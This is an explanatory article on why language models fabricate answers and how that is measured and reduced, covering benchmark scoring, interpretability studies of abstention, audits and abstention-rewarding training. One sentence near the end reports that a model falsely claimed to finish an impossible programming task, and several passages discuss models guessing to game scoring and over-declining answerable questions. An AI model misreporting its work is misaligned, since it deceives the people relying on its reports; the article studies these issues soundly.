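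Much of this effect comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the question mentions it. When the researchers scored the ordinary answers with a penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. The open rubric matters most at a penalty of zero, where the check raises accuracy by one or two points instead of lowering it. But the researchers used a different check there. Because abstaining is pointless at a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers. The results therefore don't quite show that the same safeguard helps under every scoring rule.

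Stating the penalty also changed the models' behavior when no check was used. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose. But they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

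This was a small demonstration with one kind of question and one safeguard. Nobody trained a model on open rubrics for it, so it doesn't show that better scoring would produce models that decline in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the usual tests have the advantage of resembling real use. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers.

### Raters and unfamiliar facts

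Post-training also uses human raters, who compare answers, and developers train the model towards the kind the raters prefer. A rater who can't check a date may well prefer "30 September" to "sometime in autumn", and training on such preferences would then reward confident errors much as an exam does. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and training on human ratings has also reduced hallucinations overall. Automatic graders have a similar weakness. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

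The closest evidence compares how confident models are in their errors before and after post-training. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that Mistral, a small open model, gave to the first token of its wrong answers. About 20 per cent of the pretrained version's errors had a probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20 per cent of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher. Llama and Gemma models showed a similar shift, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning worsened GPT-4's calibration. None of this shows that the raters caused the change, because other parts of post-training could also raise a model's confidence.

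The examples that developers use in post-training may also cause hallucinations. Gekhman and colleagues studied what happens when fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, includes facts that are new to the model. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, hallucination rates can fall at first and rise later. One possible explanation is that a model can match an unfamiliar answer only by producing details that its earlier training doesn't support, and it then does the same with other questions. If so, even careful experts could teach a model to guess by writing correct answers to questions it could not have answered. The study identifies a risk, but because it dates from 2024 and concerns simple fine-tuning, it does not show how much of that risk remains in current methods.

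### What happens inside a model when it declines

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced what leads the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or decline. They broke its internal activity down into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They then identified which features raised or lowered the probability of the next word.

One of their questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. No known athlete has that name, and the assistant apologised and said it could find no record of him. But when the researchers had the same model continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which become active whenever the text has the form of a question to an assistant, so this model declines by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates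 other features, for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model then answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

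This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Apparently the name alone was enough to suppress the refusal, and the model then produced a likely title. When the researchers substantially weakened those features, the model declined. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined, but strengthening the features made it invent a paper.

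If other models work similarly, people should be most wary of answers about somewhat famous people and subjects. Kalai and colleagues make the related point in OpenAI's post that a model with no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

The Anthropic account is incomplete. The researchers expected that strengthening the unfamiliar-name features would make the model decline the Jordan question, but it did not. The changes that did work were much larger than the model's normal activity. The evidence also comes from a handful of questions to one model, which is now old.

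Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a mechanism in ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion adjustable numbers. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, including questions with no definite answer and questions about a passage that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model produced its first token, they calculated

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention.

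These scores are the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities. A positive margin favours answering. On one unanswerable question, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, which makes the leading answer token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token. In 97.6 per cent of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained.

Unanswerable questions tended to have lower margins than answerable ones. In a random pair of one each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81 per cent of the time, averaged over the models and question sets. The models therefore carry information about whether a question has an answer. But the margin still favoured answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11 to 41 per cent depending on the model.

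Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the parts of each model that determine the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while pushing all of them first towards open and then towards closed. Gates that resisted the push marked the parts that mattered. These made up about 5 per cent of a typical model and fell into two groups, one favouring answers and the other favouring abstention. Those favouring answers were more common in the earlier layers. The running total moved towards answering through roughly the first 80 per cent of a model, even when the model finally declined. It shifted towards abstention only near the end, and often not far enough.

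Amplifying each group up to threefold had the following effects, averaged across the ten models:

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Parts that favour abstention amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Parts that favour answering amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |

With much stronger amplification, the parts that favour answering almost eliminated wrongful abstention, but the parts that favour abstention did not eliminate unsupported answers even at a thousand times their normal strength. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that abstention is a late correction and is often too weak to reverse the push towards an answer.

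When the researchers removed the parts that favour abstention, the model answered more often, as expected, with 17.1 per cent of decisions changing from declining to answering and 7.8 per cent changing the other way. But removing the parts that favour answering also produced more answers, with 31.7 per cent of decisions changing to answering and only 3.4 per cent to declining. This is probably because the method selects parts that raise the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. These parts therefore also help the model tell the two apart, and it loses much of that ability without them.

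Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default, while these ten models build towards an answer and correct themselves late. Both accounts may be right, because the two studies used different models, methods and questions, and a question about an unknown athlete differs from one about a passage with a missing fact. In both accounts, a model can give an unsupported answer because its mechanism for declining fails, even though it contains signs that it should decline.

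### Confident errors about familiar facts

Nguyen and colleagues leave out wrong answers to questions that do have answers. Simhi and colleagues examined an especially awkward kind, in which a model gets a fact right when asked directly but gets it wrong, with high confidence, in a slightly different setting. They kept only trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put a short introduction before each one, such as a child asking for help with a school project or two students preparing for a test. In 10 to 40 per cent of the resulting errors, the model's confidence was above the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

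Chance alone does not explain these confident errors. For Llama on one set of questions, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27 per cent, compared with less than 4 per cent for equally large random selections of errors. Confident errors also appeared in a larger Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, at similar levels of confidence.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the work and also tested whether the correct fact was really in the model. They used steering, which changes a model's internal activity to push it towards true answers. Steering can't supply a fact the model never learned, so it should help only where the fact is present. It corrected up to 22 per cent of the errors on facts the model had shown it could give, and less than 8 per cent of the errors on other facts. Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors on known facts came with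 high confidence.

Results from the Alice and Bob introduction call for some caution. The introduction describes Alice as the smarter student, has Bob answer the questions, and says that guessing is better than not answering because trying can earn partial credit. A model that answers wrongly as Bob may be imitating a weaker student taking an exam that rewards guessing. Models still make confident errors with the child's introduction, which assigns no such role, so imitation can't explain all of them. Simhi and colleagues also counted any answer that differed from the reference answer as wrong, so they may have rejected some acceptable answers.

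Confident errors limit what better scoring can achieve, because a penalty for wrong answers discourages a model from answering only when its confidence is low. A penalty of 9, for example, sets the threshold for answering at 90 per cent confidence, so a model that is 95 per cent confident in a wrong answer still has reason to give it. Such a model needs to estimate its own reliability more accurately before the penalty can help.

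### Would people accept a chatbot that declines?

One commercial objection to all this is that people use chatbots to get answers, so a company whose product often said "I don't know" might lose them to a competitor whose product always answered. GPT-5-mini declined 63 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, which would be intolerable in an everyday assistant. Safeguards also cost money, since the consistency check calls the model three times for every question. The check withholds some right answers too. With Gemini 3 Pro, the developer would lose 10 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 19 wrong ones.

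Experiments on models' internal workings strengthen this objection. Before any intervention, the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested declined about a third of the questions they could have answered from the available information or general knowledge. Amplifying the parts of the models that favour declining prevented some unsupported answers, but it caused almost as many new refusals of answerable questions. Users would have good reason to dislike a model that became more cautious in this way.

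SimpleQA exaggerates how often a cautious model would decline users' questions, because few people ask about subjects as obscure as Santa Anna's years as vice president. A model that declines 63 per cent of SimpleQA questions might decline few ordinary ones. When GPT-5-mini had to guess at the questions it would otherwise have declined, about ten in eleven of the extra answers were wrong, so even users who dislike refusals might be glad to do without those answers. OpenAI released this model, which suggests that the company considered this much caution acceptable in a product.

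Besides answering or refusing, chatbots can also give the part of an answer that they have good grounds for, ask what the user means, or offer a guess and label it as one. Kalai and colleagues say that they divided responses into right, wrong and abstaining for simplicity, and that tests should eventually take account of phrases such as "I would guess". If a chatbot says that PGGB might be a film industry body but that it isn't sure, the user can look that up.

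The objection is therefore strong against a chatbot that applies one strict threshold to every question, but much weaker against one that declines mainly when its answer would probably be wrong. None of these experiments measured whether customers would keep using such a chatbot. Since users seldom say how sure they need an answer to be, the developer has to choose a default threshold. A threshold that suits a student making revision cards could be dangerously low for someone checking a lift's weight limit.

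## How to measure how often a model makes things up

A "hallucination rate" can be the share of all answers that are false, the share of attempted answers that are false, or something else. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86 per cent on a test where it answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly. Both figures can be true because this hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly.

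AA-Omniscience is a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its results depend on which questions the company asks, whether the model can look things up, what counts as an error, what total the company divides the errors by and who grades the answers. Other tests differ on these points and often produce different rankings.

### The questions and the instructions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question has a short, exact answer. The answer to one is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer to another is the county that contained a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

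A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, then rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. The company also tested the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. A difficult set separates good models from each other, but its error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. A model that often invents the location of an Arkansas farm may rarely get a common question wrong.

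The models receive no documents and cannot search the web, so the test measures what they can recall from training. The instructions tell the model to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. They don't state the penalty for an error, so they only partly follow the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Such instructions can matter a great deal. GPT-5-mini, for example, made many more errors on SimpleQA when the prompt told it to guess.

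### What to divide by

Another model grades each answer as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Artificial Analysis then calculates three numbers:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index, which the company now calls the Net Score, runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and any other response scores zero.

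*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that GPT-5.5 got 57 of every 100 questions right and had a hallucination rate of 85.53 per cent. That rate is the share of the remaining 43 questions that the model answered wrongly, which comes to about 37. It gave a partial answer or declined on the other 6. The index is therefore 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the published score.

This calculation mixes two reasoning settings of GPT-5.5. The accuracy and the index are for the highest setting ("xhigh"), while the hallucination rate is for the one below ("high"). Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 56 per cent at the lower setting, which would make the index about 18.

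The same article gives the index and the hallucination rate of two rival models, and the formulas yield the rest:

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 29% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 30% | 36% | 26 |

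GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, Gemini the best index, and Claude the lowest hallucination rate. The fourth column shows how often an answer from each model is wrong, and Gemini and Claude are almost level there.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer, instead of declining to answer, when it doesn't know the right one. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91 per cent for that model and explained that it applies to such cases, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten of all the model's answers are invented. If a model gets half the questions right, a rate of 91 per cent means that it still answers about 45 per cent of all the questions wrongly.

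The hallucination rate can also make a more knowledgeable model look worse. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers to 100 questions, but one gets 50 right and the other 70. Their hallucination rates are 20/50, or 40 per cent, and 20/30, or 67 per cent. The second model has the higher rate, despite making the same number of errors, because the rate divides errors by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly.

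A model that declines every question is useless but has a hallucination rate of zero. Its index would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when the test came out. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but found that every model attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions.

### Current rates

In November 2025 only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39 per cent each, but had hallucination rates of 81 and 64 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with an index of 13, mainly because it was more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's, or about 53 per cent.

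Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 33 points, though its share of right answers was only about 2 percentage points higher. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from fewer wrong answers, which suggests that developers can reduce fabrication without teaching a model many more facts. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with 44 points, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

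Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set with version 1.1, from October 2026, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published, along with those that had become too easy, and added new ones. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 43 on the old set and 46 on the new one doesn't show that the model improved.

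The figures below are for the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026. The net scores, Gemini's hallucination rate and Fable's accuracy come from the page, and the other figures are calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Net Score | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
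| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | at most about 66% | at most about 18% | at most about 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Fable gives more right answers than any other model on the list, but also four or five times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. Since Argon isn't among the top three by net score, it must have got fewer than half the questions right. On the old set, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion adjustable numbers, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. When it didn't have the full answer, it almost always declined or gave part of it.

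Overall scores also hide differences between subjects. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. All the questions are in English, and many sources come from English-speaking countries, so the ranking may not hold for questions asked in Polish about Polish tax law.

### What counts as an error, and who decides

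An answer's grade can depend on small rules in the grading instructions. The right heating value for coal coke is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. Another question is which version of NumPy, a software library, introduced a certain feature. The right answer is 1.5.0, and the grader marks "1.5" as incorrect, though few people would call this a hallucination. If a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader treats the question as not attempted, although Ginet is right.

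AA-Omniscience grades a false answer as "incorrect" whatever its origin. A date the model made up counts the same as one it copied from a mistaken web page or one that somebody planted in its training data. The benchmark's hallucination rate is therefore only an approximate measure of fabrication.

Jackson and colleagues compared four models as graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed most closely with human graders. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini grader with GPT-5.6 Luna. The company updated several tests at the same time, and most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index moved by less than a point. That index combines many tests, so AA-Omniscience scores could have changed more.

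An OpenAI model wrote the original questions and another now grades the answers, which is a weakness. Jackson and colleagues admit that the wording could suit GPT-5 and related models. The results show no sign of a large advantage, since GPT-5 scored below zero and Google's and Anthropic's models now lead. The company that runs the test also checks whether its published questions give models an unfair advantage, for example because developers trained on them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

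### Tests with a supplied document

A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract needs to know whether the summary matches the contract. Faithfulness tests measure this. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs a well-known one in which models summarise supplied documents and another model looks for statements that the document does not support. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain such a statement. Because the test checks summaries only against the document, it counts a true fact from elsewhere as an error but not a false statement copied from the document.

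Tests of factual accuracy and tests of faithfulness to a source text cannot replace each other. A model could know very little and still summarise well, and most of the unsupported statements that Ravichander and colleagues examined came from mishandling the text, not from adding outside information. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* therefore treats factual and faithful output as separate abilities.

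Summary length also affects the results of these tests. Suppose each statement in a summary has a 2 per cent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary of 5 statements then has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, and a summary of 20 statements about a 33 per cent chance. A test that measures the share of faulty summaries will therefore favour models that write little. Measuring the share of faulty statements avoids this bias.

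Some newer tests check documents that models write for tasks resembling professional work. In a test built with the legal software company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives models legal tasks and checks the resulting documents against the source files. A document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The resulting score is closer to what a law firm needs to know than a score on isolated legal facts.

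### Tests that combine several abilities

Google's FACTS benchmark has four parts: answers based on a supplied document, answers from memory, answers with web search, and descriptions of images. These scores come from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), a lightly edited AI-generated summary of Google's paper. The last column is the plain average of the four scores.

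| Model | Document | Memory | Search | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

The average obscures differences between the parts of the test. GPT-5 is slightly ahead of Gemini on documents, and Claude's score more than doubles from the memory part to the search part. Those two parts test different tasks, so the increase doesn't measure how much search improves the answer to a given question.

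A model's accuracy falls when it declines to answer, as well as when it answers incorrectly. Hacks/Hackers is therefore mistaken to conclude from Gemini's 68.8 per cent that even the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, declined 45 per cent of the memory questions. GPT-5 declined 13 per cent, and its accuracy was 64.3 per cent on the questions it attempted and about 56 per cent overall.

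Claude models could do badly on the memory part of FACTS and well on AA-Omniscience at about the same time because AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate rewards models for declining to answer, whereas the main FACTS score treats declining as a failure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that three Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates on its test in November 2025. Google designed FACTS, and a Google model came first. The company keeps some of the questions private and accepts models from other developers, but the results would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the test.

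### Audits of news and health answers

Audits test the products that people use, and human experts usually judge the answers. In a 2025 audit organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31 per cent of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20 per cent, and these included outdated information as well as invented details. The 45 per cent figure therefore covers much more than hallucination, and the 20 per cent figure also includes other errors.

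A 2026 audit in the journal *BMJ Open* put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots and rated 49.6 per cent of the 250 answers as somewhat or highly problematic. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* reports that Grok had the highest share of problematic answers, at 58 per cent, followed by ChatGPT at 52 and Meta AI at 50. Each chatbot gave only 50 answers, so Grok and ChatGPT differ by three answers, which is too few to show that one is safer than the other.

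The researchers chose many questions that were likely to provoke errors, so the audit doesn't show that half of all health answers are bad. For example, "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?" assumes that such therapies exist, and a good answer has to reject the assumption. People do ask such questions, so it is useful to know that the chatbots rarely refused and often left out necessary warnings. An answer could also count as problematic for being incomplete, even if nothing in it was false. The chatbots ran on models that are now old, a common problem with audits because experts need months to grade answers and publish the results.

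The same audit found many incomplete or fabricated references. It cites earlier work on over 500 references supplied by three chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Only 32 per cent of these references were accurate, and close to half were partly or wholly invented. Findings about references may be more useful to a reader than the overall figure, because anyone can look up a reference.

### Whether more reasoning helps

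Developers can often choose how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. On AA-Omniscience, extra reasoning at the top of the range makes little difference. GPT-5.5 was 57 per cent accurate at its highest level and 56 per cent at its second-highest. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 44 points at its "high" level and 43 at the level above. GPT-5 had a high hallucination rate at both its "minimal" and "high" levels.

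One would expect this for arbitrary facts, since reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Reasoning could help a model recognise that it is guessing and decline to answer, but it might also lead the model to argue plausibly for a guess. A longer answer also gives the model more chances to make a false statement.

How developers train a model seems to matter more than whether it reasons. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini both reason before they answer, yet o4-mini made far more errors on SimpleQA. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. To find out whether reasoning makes a model hallucinate more or less, researchers need to test the same model at different reasoning levels on the same questions.

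### Before trusting a published rate

A buyer should first ask the seller how many questions the model answered correctly, answered partly correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. These four counts are enough to work out every rate in this section, whereas a single percentage may hide hundreds of refusals or guesses. The buyer should also ask for the exact model, its reasoning level, the test date and whether search was on, because a report can easily combine numbers from two settings, as GPT-5.5's figures show.

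The best model then depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, who will check them anyway, but it is very unlikely to be true for a pharmacist.

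The test should also resemble the work. For summaries of contracts, a faithfulness test on long legal documents is more useful than any score for recalling facts. When a model carries out tasks by itself, neither kind of test is enough, because the model can also make false claims about what it has done. AA-Omniscience doesn't test for such claims. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of trials, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

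An organisation with a particular use in mind can test a model on questions from its own work, with answers that its staff have checked. The test needs enough questions to give a reasonably precise error rate. If a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, its true error rate could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent, so another model with 7 errors may be no better. With 1,000 questions and 100 errors, the range narrows to roughly 8 to 12 per cent.

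## What reduces fabricated answers

Developers can train a model to decline when it lacks the answer. People who use a finished model can change the prompt, ask several times, supply documents or check the answer against a source. Each method reduces errors in at least some tests, but most also lead to fewer right answers, so an error rate means little without the share of right answers.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

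This kind of training resembles a long series of exams. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores every attempt against the known answer, and an algorithm makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely in future. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for "I don't know", and they tried several values of *r*. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should answer only when

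*p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

The researchers trained two small open models, Granite (2 billion adjustable numbers) and Qwen (4 billion), on about 8,000 questions. Each training run took about a day. The table shows the results for four-option questions from medical entrance exams.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
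| Before training | None | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

When declining earned −0.5, neither model ever declined, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options earns the same on average. Qwen made clearly fewer errors only at the highest reward, where it lost about one right answer for every error it avoided. Granite stopped answering altogether. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

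On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, the model had declined only 0.03 per cent of these problems, so the algorithm hardly ever had an abstention to reward. The researchers then tried fine-tuning the model first, on examples where "I don't know" replaced a random 30 per cent of the answers. After this step and the reward training, wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 per cent and right answers from 46 to 35 per cent. The model trained with the reward alone got 66 per cent right, 31 points more than the model given both steps.

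Larger models have done better. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion adjustable numbers, using rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. On average across four sets of factual questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5 per cent, while its right answers fell only from 32.1 to 31.0 per cent. When the researchers scored an abstention as badly as an error, Llama's right answers rose to 36.7 per cent, but its wrong answers rose to 63.3 per cent.

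The difference comes from how the algorithm compares attempts at the same question. Suppose two attempts are wrong and two are "I don't know". If right answers, abstentions and errors each get a different score, the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If another attempt is right, it gains the most, and the abstentions may fall below the average. With only two scores, errors and abstentions count the same, so training never favors abstaining over guessing.

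### When training produces a model that declines everything

Granite declined every question, which is a known failure of this method. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts contain errors and abstentions but no right answer, and every such group pushes the model towards abstaining. Once the model declines everything, all its attempts get the same score, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

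They adjust the reward for each question to avoid this. If at least one of the model's attempts at a question is right, it presumably knows the answer, so errors and "I don't know" both score −1. If no attempt is right, "I don't know" scores 1 and an error scores −1. The first stage of training rewards only right answers on part of the data, so that the model learns to recall what it can before it learns caution. The second stage uses the new reward for every question. The results below are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

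| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt allows abstention) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL makes fewer errors and gives more right answers than the untrained model. Training on this kind of question can raise right answers much further, as the second row shows. The model in that row gives 13.6 more right answers per hundred questions than KARL, but also 27 more wrong ones. On biomedical questions, which were not part of its training, KARL cut errors from 43.9 to 9.5 per cent and slightly raised right answers, from 55.8 to 57.7 per cent.

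KARL's reward is also vulnerable to lucky guesses. A model that guesses blindly eight times on a four-option question has a 90 per cent chance of being right at least once, and the method would then penalise it for abstaining. Lucky guesses are much rarer on open questions like those in the table.

Developers usually include a penalty in such training for drifting too far from the original model. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this penalty may fail to prevent the collapse. If *a* is the probability that the model answers, the training signals from the reward and the penalty both contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers one time in a hundred. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets hardly any signal to start again. Meanwhile, its average score rises from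 below zero to zero, which looks like progress to the developer.

According to the analysis by Che's group, the collapse happens only if answering everything would score worse than declining everything. The results for Granite and Qwen fit this. Without the option to abstain, Granite was right 46.8 per cent of the time, so answering everything scored −0.06 on average. It almost stopped answering when "I don't know" scored 0, but not when it scored −0.25. Qwen would score 0.35 by answering everything, and it still answered most questions when abstaining scored 0.3. Jha and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though, and the proof needs other conditions, such as a limited confidence signal that all questions share. Che's group admit that part of their theory doesn't cover ordinary chatbot models. They did reproduce the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, which stopped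 answering questions it could still solve. In their only run with a model of 7 billion, the model eventually began to answer again.

They also found that a popular training algorithm can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. The algorithm divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. If a group has one answer and seven abstentions, the spread is proportional to the size of the answer's score, so dividing by the spread removes that size. A penalty of 4.5, which should set the threshold for answering at 82 per cent, then works like a penalty of 1, which sets it at 50 per cent.

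Their solution is to take abstention out of the training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. It earns credit for a right answer, and its confidence report earns

1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time earns 0.79 on average by reporting 0.7 but only 0.70 by reporting certainty, so honest reports pay best. The developer then withholds answers below a chosen confidence, and can use a stricter cutoff for medical questions than for trivia without training the model again.

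### Stating the cost of an error in the prompt

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can tell it the penalty for an error. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt with three parts. The first asks the model to state its confidence. The second sets out the scoring, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so the model should answer only if it is more than 70 per cent confident. The third lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The only overhead is a little extra text with each question.

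The researchers used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The table shows right and wrong answers per hundred questions, calculated from the published percentage of questions answered and the percentage of those answers that were wrong.

| Model | Plain question: right / wrong | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 / 52 | 23 / 6 | 36 / 20 |
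| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 / 44 | 48 / 23 | 48 / 23 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 31 / 66 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 23 |

With GPT-5 mini, the full prompt prevented 32 errors but also lost 9 right answers. The short instruction made the model much more cautious. Compared with the short instruction, the full prompt produced 13 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones, so which result is better depends on how much harm an error does. With Gemini, the two prompts did equally well. With Llama, the short instruction was useless because the model declined nearly every question.

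After every abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to see what it had withheld. With the full I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini had withheld 64 per cent of its wrong answers and 19 per cent of its right ones. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which the model gave each answer a confidence score and a program withheld the answers with the lowest scores. This worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini. When both methods answered 56 per cent of the questions, 32 per cent of the answers were wrong with the simpler method and 36 per cent with I-CALM. I-CALM was better on Llama and slightly better on Gemini.

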